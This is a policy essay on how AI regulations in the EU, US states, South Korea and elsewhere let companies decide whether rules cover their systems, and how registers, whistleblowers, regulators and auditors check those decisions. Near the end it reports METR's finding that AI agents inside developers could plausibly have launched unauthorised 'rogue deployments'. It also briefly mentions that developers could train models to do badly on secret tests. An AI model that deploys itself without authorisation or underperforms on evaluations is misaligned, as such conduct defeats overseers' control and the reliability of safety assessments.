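A company that considers itself outside a rule could disclose that it or its system exists, that it claims to be outside the rule, its reasons, and the evidence for them. For example, the company might sell software in the EU that summarises job applications for recruiters, and consider the software low-risk.

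| What the company discloses | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The names of the software and its maker | Whether a product on sale appears in the official register |
| Claim | The software is exempt because it only does preparatory work | Whether the claim fits the company's advertising |
| Reasons | Recruiters still read every application themselves | Whether the reasons would justify the claim if they were true |
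| Evidence | Records of how long recruiters spent on each application | Whether the reasons are true |

### How a provider exempts its own system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of these disclosures from a company that claims an exemption. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk. Under Article 6(3), the system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. According to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

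- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by job title.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a reference.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result. An example is software that notices when an examiner's marks suddenly rise.
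- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work. Software that copies dates and job titles from applications is probably exempt, but if it also predicts how well each applicant would do the job, it is profiling them. Software that writes summaries is harder to classify, because a summary that leaves out half of an applicant's experience may shape the recruiter's decision even though it gives no score.

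The provider, the company that supplies the system, first decides whether the exemption applies. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, so the provider's decision is not final.

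A provider can also avoid the high-risk category without using Article 6(3), by claiming that it never intended its system for a use on the list, and it then has nothing to register. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this route harder to abuse. Under the draft, ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. An AI assistant advertised for every kind of office work could count as intended for recruitment unless all its materials consistently exclude that use.

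The Act required the Commission to issue these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on the draft in May. The guidelines will not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed registration

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments from November 2025, would have ended registration for systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request. The Commission argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them was a "disproportionate compliance burden". The law firm Morrison Foerster agreed in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* and described the change as a relief for a vast number of businesses.

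This argument assumes that the provider has classified its system correctly. If so, the register adds little, but the main reason to register exempted systems is to help others find those that providers have classified wrongly. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not prepare an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical.

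Two EU data protection bodies opposed the deletion in January: the board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions (EDPS). They warned that the change would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the two bodies expected some providers to invoke the exemption without critical analysis, and customers to find it harder to check what they were buying.

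EU governments adopted their negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two committees of the European Parliament reported on 18 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). On 6 May, the negotiators agreed to keep registration but simplify it. Their text, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The final regulation, published on EUR-Lex, keeps that phrase and deletes two items from the list of information that a provider must register. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

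Statewatch's *Annex II* gives the 2024 wording of the two items, which were a "short summary of the grounds" for considering the system not high-risk and a list of the member states where the system was available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows the entries that remain.

| Information about an exempted system | 2024 text | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, system name, purpose and status | In the register | Not in the register | In the register |
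| The Article 6(3) condition that the provider relies on | In the register | Not in the register | In the register |
| Short summary of the provider's reasons | In the register | Not in the register | Not in the register |
| Member states where the system is available | In the register | Not in the register | Not in the register |
| Full assessment | For authorities, on request | For authorities, on request | For authorities, on request |

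Under the compromise, the register still shows that the system exists and that the provider has made the claim, but it no longer includes the reasons. This probably saves providers little work, because they have to write the full assessment anyway and could summarise it in a paragraph. They benefit more from not having to defend their reasons in public against competitors, journalists and people who might sue.

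Outsiders lose more, because the entry for the recruitment software would show that its provider relies on the condition about preparatory work, but not why the provider thinks the summaries don't influence recruiters or amount to profiling. They could still compare the entry with the provider's advertising. A promise that the software will pick the ten best candidates, for example, would be hard to reconcile with the claim that its work is preparatory.

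Removing the list of countries may matter more to regulators than to the public. An official in Portugal can no longer tell from the register which exempted systems are available there, and so can't use it to decide which assessments to request. Providers that accept the high-risk label still have to list their countries, although officials have more reason to look for misclassified systems among those claimed to be exempt.

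The compromise kept an important advantage of the 2024 text, which is that people can draw a conclusion from a missing entry. If an employer cannot find a piece of recruitment software in the register, either the provider maintains that it never intended the software for recruitment, or it has failed to register. Under the Commission's proposal, a missing entry could also have meant a lawful exemption, much as a missing notice from a New York employer could mean that the hiring law did not apply. The public cannot use this check for police, migration and border systems, because the Act puts their entries in a section that only officials can read.

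Article 6 will apply to the systems on the list from 2 December 2027, so it is too early to know how many providers will exempt themselves or how often authorities will ask to see their reasons.

### Registration and summaries in New York and California

Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers register if they accept that the law covers them. A company that concludes that its revenue or training compute is too low files nothing and gives no reasons. Its absence from the register can still raise doubts if outside researchers have estimated that its model passed the compute threshold. But the register does not list models, so it does not show whether a registered company has an undisclosed internal one.

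California's SB 53 has no register of covered developers. When a large developer publishes its safety framework, it reveals that it considers itself covered. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish one, so it may give no public sign that the law covers it until it releases a model.

Kwon and Casper note that the confidential summaries of internal-use risk in both states leave out the underlying evaluation data, and that neither state has an independent way to verify them. Officials therefore see only a developer's conclusions and perhaps its reasons. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators an anonymised yearly report on critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require a similar report on the summaries. If several companies told the office that internal risks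 were rising, legislators might never hear about it.

SB 53 also lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer decides what to remove, but where possible it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can compare the two versions later. The AI Act's national security exclusion does not require a state body to give any such explanation or keep any such record.

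The ban on false statements does less to expose wrong scope decisions than it might seem, because it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this exemption when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. A developer that sincerely but carelessly declares its model safe can still break the law if the declaration was unreasonable.

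But the ban covers only statements about the catastrophic risks of a frontier developer's models, how the developer manages those risks and, for large developers, how they follow their frameworks. A false claim to have used less than 10²⁶ operations might not fall under any of these. A company that says nothing about its training compute has made no statement to challenge.

### When silence counts as bad news

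Under some conditions, companies would disclose their position even if no law required it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their products and can prove it, and who may keep quiet but cannot lie. Sceptical buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so every seller except the worst is better off disclosing.

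Five hypothetical developers have models with danger scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each developer can prove its model's score, and a regulator inspects each one as closely as it thinks the model deserves.

1. If nobody discloses, the regulator assumes the average score of 50 for every model. The developers at 10 and 30 can reduce their inspections by proving their scores, so they do.
2. The regulator now knows that the silent developers average 70. The developer at 50 is better off disclosing.
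3. The average of the remaining two is 80, so the developer at 70 also discloses.
4. Only one developer is still silent, and the regulator can infer that its score is 90.

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops early if disclosure harms developers enough. Suppose publishing a score harms a developer as much as 15 extra points of suspicion would, because it reveals secrets to competitors. The developer at 70 would gain only 10 points by disclosing, so it stays silent, and the regulator cannot distinguish it from the developer at 90.

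The argument depends on several other conditions too, and most of them fail for a model that a company uses only internally.

| Condition | Recruitment software on sale in the EU | Unreleased model in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders notice the silence | Yes, because anyone can look for the product in the register | No, unless they already know that the model exists |
| Outsiders know that the company has the information | Yes, if it claims an exemption, because it must first document an assessment | Not always, because it may not have run the relevant tests |
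| Outsiders can verify what the company discloses | Authorities can, if they request the assessment and check the facts | Rarely; even experts with unredacted evidence can disagree |
| Disclosure costs the company little | Mostly, because the entry is short | No, because details could help competitors and thieves |
| Silence costs the company something | Yes, if customers or officials ask about a missing entry | Very little, because the model has no customers |

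The first condition matters most, because nobody can draw conclusions from silence about a model they have never heard of. Famous developers are a partial exception, since outsiders can safely assume that OpenAI or Google has an unreleased model, but they don't know how many each has or which ones staff rely on. If every large developer says equally little, outsiders also can't tell from silence which one has the most to hide.

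New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that unravelling can fail even for a product that the public encounters. Few applicants would have thought worse of an employer for keeping its audit results private, because most employers published nothing and many may have had no duty to publish.

Conditions are more favourable to disclosure when a company needs something from its audience. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Investors expect such filings to be complete, and US securities law penalises a company that misleads them by leaving out important facts. A chatbot customer has much less power to demand information about an internal research model.

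Article 6(4) creates several of these conditions by law. It requires a provider to have an assessment and to register its claim, which makes a missing entry suspicious. An equivalent rule for internal models would require a developer to register each large model it considers exempt, but would still rely on the developer to reveal the model.

### Employees who report a scope decision

When a company privately decides that a rule does not cover an internal model, its staff may be the only people who can alert a regulator. They can also supply reasons and evidence that no register contains, such as the emails in which managers discussed the decision.

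SB 53's special protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection.

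These rules suit a safety researcher who thinks a test result is alarming better than they suit someone exposing a wrong decision about scope. The person who knows that a training run passed 10²⁶ operations may be an engineer who schedules the chips or an accountant who pays the electricity bill, and neither assesses safety risks. The protection also binds only frontier developers. If a company denied being a frontier developer and dismissed someone for reporting that it was one, that person might have to prove the report was true before SB 53 protected them.

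California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law, whatever their job and whether or not their employer trains frontier models. It is less useful when managers have honestly underrated a model, because that may not be a violation. An employee would then have to rely on SB 53's protection for reports of danger, and a specific and substantial danger is hard to show when the model has not yet harmed anyone.

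Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026. Employees there can turn to the state's general labour law, which also protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

The EU's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. To qualify, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it. A worker who reasonably believes that the Act covers an internal model should keep this protection even if a court later decides that the model is not covered. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, which helps people reporting a contrived reading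 of an exemption.

National security is again an exception. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so an intelligence officer who doubts that a system qualifies for the Act's security exclusion could commit a crime by disclosing classified details about it.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers at OpenAI had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about agreements that they said illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. That complaint concerned the freedom to report, not a company's decision about whether a rule applied to it. Reports about such decisions are hard to trace because the channels are confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must give legislators and the governor an anonymised yearly report on what employees have disclosed under SB 53. It may show how many people came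 forward, but not whether any company changed its position.

Whistleblowers are also an unreliable check on honest mistakes. Somebody has to believe the company is wrong and care enough to risk a career over it. If a whole team misreads a rule in the same way, nobody will report the mistake.

### What disclosure costs

The risk of disclosure depends on which of the four kinds of information a company reveals. Its name and the condition it relies on reveal very little. Reasons can reveal how a product works, and evidence may include test results that show a thief which company's model is the best at hacking. Legislators have therefore had good grounds to publish claims and reserve the evidence for officials. But this division works only if officials use their access, because an assessment that an authority may request but never does has no more effect on a provider than a private one.

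Paperwork is another burden, and it falls most heavily on small companies. A start-up with ten simple tools on the high-risk list has to assess and register each one, even if all ten are obviously exempt. This is the best argument for the shorter EU entry. It is a weaker argument for having no entry at all, because most of the work goes into the assessment, which the Commission's proposal would have kept.

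Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A manager who expects a study of internal use to produce an alarming result may decide not to commission it, because SB 53 would require the company to send the state a summary.

Under Article 6(4), a provider cannot lawfully claim the exemption without an assessment. However, it can still write a superficial assessment, and since July 2026 it no longer has to publish even a summary that would let outsiders notice. SB 53's good-faith exemption reduces developers' fear of being penalized for an honest statement about a model's risk that later turns out to be wrong, which gives them less reason to keep their assessments vague.

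## Regulators and courts as the final judge of scope

A company's reasons for claiming an exemption constrain it only if somebody can reject them. Rules with an outside judge usually still let the company say first whether it is exempt, but a regulator or court can overrule it. The judge's task is easiest when the rule depends on a number.

### Counting training compute

Engineers estimate the compute that went into a model of the usual design with a short formula:

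**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

- **C** is the number of operations.
- **N** is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.
- **D** is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text.

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

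Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for its heavier duties, but 36% of the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois use. Anyone who knows the two inputs can check the result in a minute, without testing the model or judging how dangerous it is.

Small changes to the design can move the model across a threshold.

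| Change to the model | Estimated operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| It trains on 42 trillion tokens | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, barely |
| Only 40 billion parameters work on each token | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| It learns as much from a sixth of the tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The last two rows reflect real techniques that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, cite as reasons to distrust compute as a measure of danger. "Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each input. Griffin, a Google DeepMind design, performed about as well as standard models trained on more than six times as many tokens, though the table assumes that this saving would hold for a much larger model. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, to get strong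 abilities with a fraction of the compute.

Compute thresholds therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. A developer may also stop training just below a threshold to avoid the rule, which could leave the model more prone to errors. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still want clear thresholds, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. Legislators can cover some of the missed models by adding more thresholds. For instance, a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies bans certain deals involving models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but sets the limit at 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

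Developers also have some discretion in how they count training compute. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, including 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the model's practice answers. If the developer counts everything, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the state laws apply. If it treats generating the answers as use of the model rather than training, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and the laws do not apply. The second reading is strained because this kind of training is impossible without the answers, but failed training runs and text written by other models raise similar questions. A regulator could settle most of these questions by publishing a counting method, which is far easier than determining whether a model is dangerous.

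### Presumption and rebuttal in the EU

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider can still argue that the model lacks these capabilities, but it has to persuade the Commission.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page states that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that its model will meet it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, legislators set the early deadline because developers plan large training runs and reserve the computing power in advance. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would know from its plan that the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵. The model would pass 10²⁵ after about 4.2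 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It might show, for example, that most of the compute was used to process video and that the model is poor at science and programming. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model stays covered. An inconclusive case therefore goes against the provider, whereas under California's SB 53 the Attorney General would have to prove that a developer had crossed the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, but it also does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime, so the provider gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

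The Commission may also designate a model without a notification if it discovers that the provider should have reported it. It may designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria that include its size, test results and number of business users. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it offers new reasons, and can challenge the designation in the EU courts, as it can any binding Commission decision.

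The European Commission says it can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to find such models. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for the heavier duties, according to the Commission's *Article 90* page. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority, under the implementing rules on EUR-Lex. The office must then process the alert within two weeks but may close it without taking any measures, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

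It is unclear whether the Commission has rejected a rebuttal, designated a model or received an alert since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it accepts, so a model could come off the list without outsiders learning why.

These powers are strongest against a known model whose provider disputes its status, and weaker against an internal model the provider has never mentioned.

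### Systems wrongly classed as not high-risk

National authorities have a separate power to overrule providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption for systems on the Act's high-risk list. Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate the classification. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline, and the provider must correct every such system it has on the EU market.

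Under Article 80, a provider that misclassified its system by honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting the mistake in time, but one that did so to escape the rules faces a fine even if it then complies. This gives honest providers little reason to over-classify their systems. However, the authority has to establish the provider's motive, and its best evidence would probably be the assessment that the provider had to write before claiming the exemption. If a recruitment company's assessment records that its software profiles applicants, and the company registered the software as preparatory work anyway, the motive is fairly plain, whereas a short, vague assessment would prove much less.

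The authority's first difficulty is finding a reason to investigate. Under Article 80, authorities must take the EU register into account when choosing what to check, but the register no longer includes the provider's reasons.

Nobody yet knows how well this works, because an authority that reclassified a system before December 2027 would have no high-risk duties to enforce. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex cites the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing those duties.

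### South Korea's confirmation procedure

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives companies that are unsure whether its rules for "high-impact" AI apply to them a way to ask the government. The Act imposes extra duties on such AI, which it defines as AI that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Under Article 33, a company must review whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. It may then ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer, and the ministry can consult an expert committee.

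A bank might use software to sort loan applications into the order in which staff will read them. The software rejects nobody, but applicants at the bottom of the pile may wait longer or get a more hurried decision. The bank could reasonably classify the software as covered by the rule or not. A ruling from the ministry would spare the bank needless safeguards or a later dispute, and the ministry would learn from repeated questions of this kind where its definition is unclear.

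The procedure does much less about strategic errors, because a company that expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to ask. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order corrections, but the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that wants to avoid the high-impact label risks little by not asking. The EU's duty to notify deals better with such companies, because failing to notify is itself a violation.

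### How American nuclear plants screen their own changes

Notification and confirmation both work poorly for a system that changes every week. Nuclear power plants have a similar problem, because their operators constantly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update control equipment, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not approve every change in advance. Its rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets each plant's operator decide which changes need approval.

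The plant starts from its safety analysis report, which describes the plant and calculates what would happen in a range of accidents. The NRC reviews the original report before it licenses the plant. Under the version of the rule that the NRC adopted in 1999, a change needs a licence amendment if it alters the plant's technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. Some of these ask whether the change would:

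- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent, or its consequences more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of calculation in the report.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed puts a number on "more than minimal", though the phrase looks as vague as "extensively" in SB 53. An increase in the radiation dose from an accident generally counts as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25, the gap is 20, so the plant can make a change that adds 2 rem or less. A change that adds 3 needs the NRC's approval, even though the total would still be far below the limit.

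When the plant evaluates a change against the criteria, it must write down why no amendment is necessary. It keeps these records and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. NRC inspectors work at every operating plant, and inspection teams review a sample of the evaluations.

Self-assessment is workable here because the plant does not write the criteria and must keep a record that an inspector may read. The plant must also compare each change with the same approved baseline, which makes it hard to hide a large change as a series of small ones.

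The rule can still fail, as it did at Southern California Edison's San Onofre plant. The company installed new steam generators of a modified design after deciding under 50.59 that most of the design changes needed no license amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many others. The plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that agency inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to question the company's evaluation. Investigators were able to reconstruct the decision from the written record, but having that record did not ensure that inspectors questioned the decision in time.

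AI developers have only parts of this arrangement. A safety framework resembles the safety analysis report, but the developer writes it and no regulator approves it. The larger gap is that nobody can calculate how much a week of retraining raises the chance of a catastrophe, whereas engineers can calculate how a new valve affects a radiation dose. Retraining may also change abilities that the developer did not mean to affect, so it is hard to limit the assessment to the intended change.

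Some criteria for AI could be factual, though. A rule could require approval, or at least notice, when a developer gives an internal model access to a new kind of tool, switches off a monitor or adds more than 10% to its training compute. Engineers could check whether these criteria were met without predicting the model's behaviour. The states also wouldn't have to wait for better tests to copy the duty to keep a written reason for each decision. Inspection would take more money and expertise, but the NRC oversees more than 90 reactors, and far fewer companies train the largest AI models.

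### The request to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could influence a model's release without a published rule. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

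OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" and had told the government which partners were taking part. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent a list and received feedback.

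OpenAI had rated Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, in tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. Axios' source said the government still intervened because Sol's abilities were comparable to those of Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials were applying a different standard, which they had not published.

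The restriction lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

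On paper, the official was right. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models". That part of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. According to the legal journal Just Security, the order does not invoke a statute that could support such a requirement. The framework was also unfinished in June, since agencies had 60 days to write it. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the official's statement named a law requiring the company to agree, so the request appears not to have been legally binding.

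OpenAI still had reason to take it seriously. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letter implicitly threatened every other developer. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly calls it an involuntary approval regime in practice. The timing suggests that fear of a similar letter decided OpenAI's response, but does not prove it, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

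Unlike the request to OpenAI, the letter to Anthropic claimed legal authority. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That rule is an awkward basis for restricting foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether export law applies at all, since it covers the release of technology, and a person who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by collecting their answers, but the essay describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain.

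An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. OpenAI's customers had no comparable order to challenge. An informal request can therefore be harder to contest than a formal order, even though it has less legal force.

### A classified threshold

The finished framework did not make scope much clearer. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to determine which models are "covered". Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. Korean companies can similarly ask their ministry, but they can read the definition first.

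Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in early August that the threshold was also classified and that officials would share it with developers only "as appropriate". The order did not classify the framework itself, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

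The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. Attackers could learn from a published list of hacking tasks what the government considers feasible, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. But a small developer that cannot see the threshold cannot tell whether it should approach the government. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler screen based on compute or capability. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, though not whether they would pass.

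### Objections to outside judges and the replies

Developers' most practical complaint is delay. Sol's review took 13 days even though it was urgent and had senior officials' attention, and an ordinary application to a small office could take months. Regulators can avoid much of this delay by letting the company act on its own view and reviewing the decision later, as they do under 50.59. That works for changes the company can reverse, but it works badly when the company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A firm deadline for the regulator would also help, but if silence counted as approval, an overworked office would approve models it had not examined.

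Officials also know less than the developer. They see a model late, for a short time and often with the developer's help, as in Sol's case. The EU's panel of experts and the American testing centre reduce this gap but do not close it. This objection is strongest for capability thresholds, where even well-informed experts disagree, and weakest for compute, where an official mainly needs the developer's records and a counting method. However, a regulator can compare several companies' unpublished results, which no single developer can do.

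A well-informed review can still cover the wrong activity. Officials examined who outside OpenAI could use Sol, but this did nothing to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Political abuse is the hardest objection to answer. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions, which may begin with safety and end with control over what models can say. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly giving one political party, but not the other, access to a new model before an election. It also points to the administration's separate legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have done the same.

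These arguments count more against unlimited discretion than against outside judges. An official who can call any model dangerous by a secret test has far more room for favouritism than one who applies a published compute threshold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessment finds unacceptably risky, but wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor who quotes this argument in Lawfare, describes the letter to Anthropic as "standardless".

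The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Courts are slower than agencies and know less about AI, so they are poorly suited to deciding at the outset whether a model is dangerous. They are better at deciding whether an official had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure and gave reasons that the evidence supports, but they need a formal decision to review. The EU's designation procedure produces such a decision, while the request to OpenAI did not.

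## Independent assessors: who chooses, pays and empowers them

Officials who know less than a developer can turn to outside experts, and several AI companies already invite them in. People call most of this work third-party assessment, a term that covers three jobs. Testers measure what a model can do. Reviewers read the developer's argument about a model and judge whether the evidence supports it. The third job, third-party determination, is deciding with authority whether the rule applies.

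| Job | Question | Example | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can the model do? | The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks with Astra | It can cite the result or disregard it |
| Reviewing | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | It may revise its report, but keeps the decision |
| Deciding | Does the rule apply? | The European Commission's designation of a model | It owes the duties unless the Commission or a court reverses the decision |

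Under most current arrangements, independent assessors only test or review. Three outside organisations tested GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, but OpenAI alone decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

Government testers need a developer's permission to test its models, even though they don't need its money. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation now has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, to test their models before release. These agreements give officials access to a model but no say over its rating.

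METR has gone furthest in combining testing and reviewing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* than developers had given in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without the company's authorisation, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This judgement about risk was METR's own, but no company had agreed to be bound by it.

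### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An assessor that doesn't make the final decision can still keep a developer honest if its reports are accurate. The best evidence on what makes such reports accurate comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

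The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee negotiated with the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a step called a back-check.
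- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing a passing number rather than measuring badly.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully about plants assigned to them than about plants that had hired them, so incentives explain the difference, rather than the auditors' skill or character.

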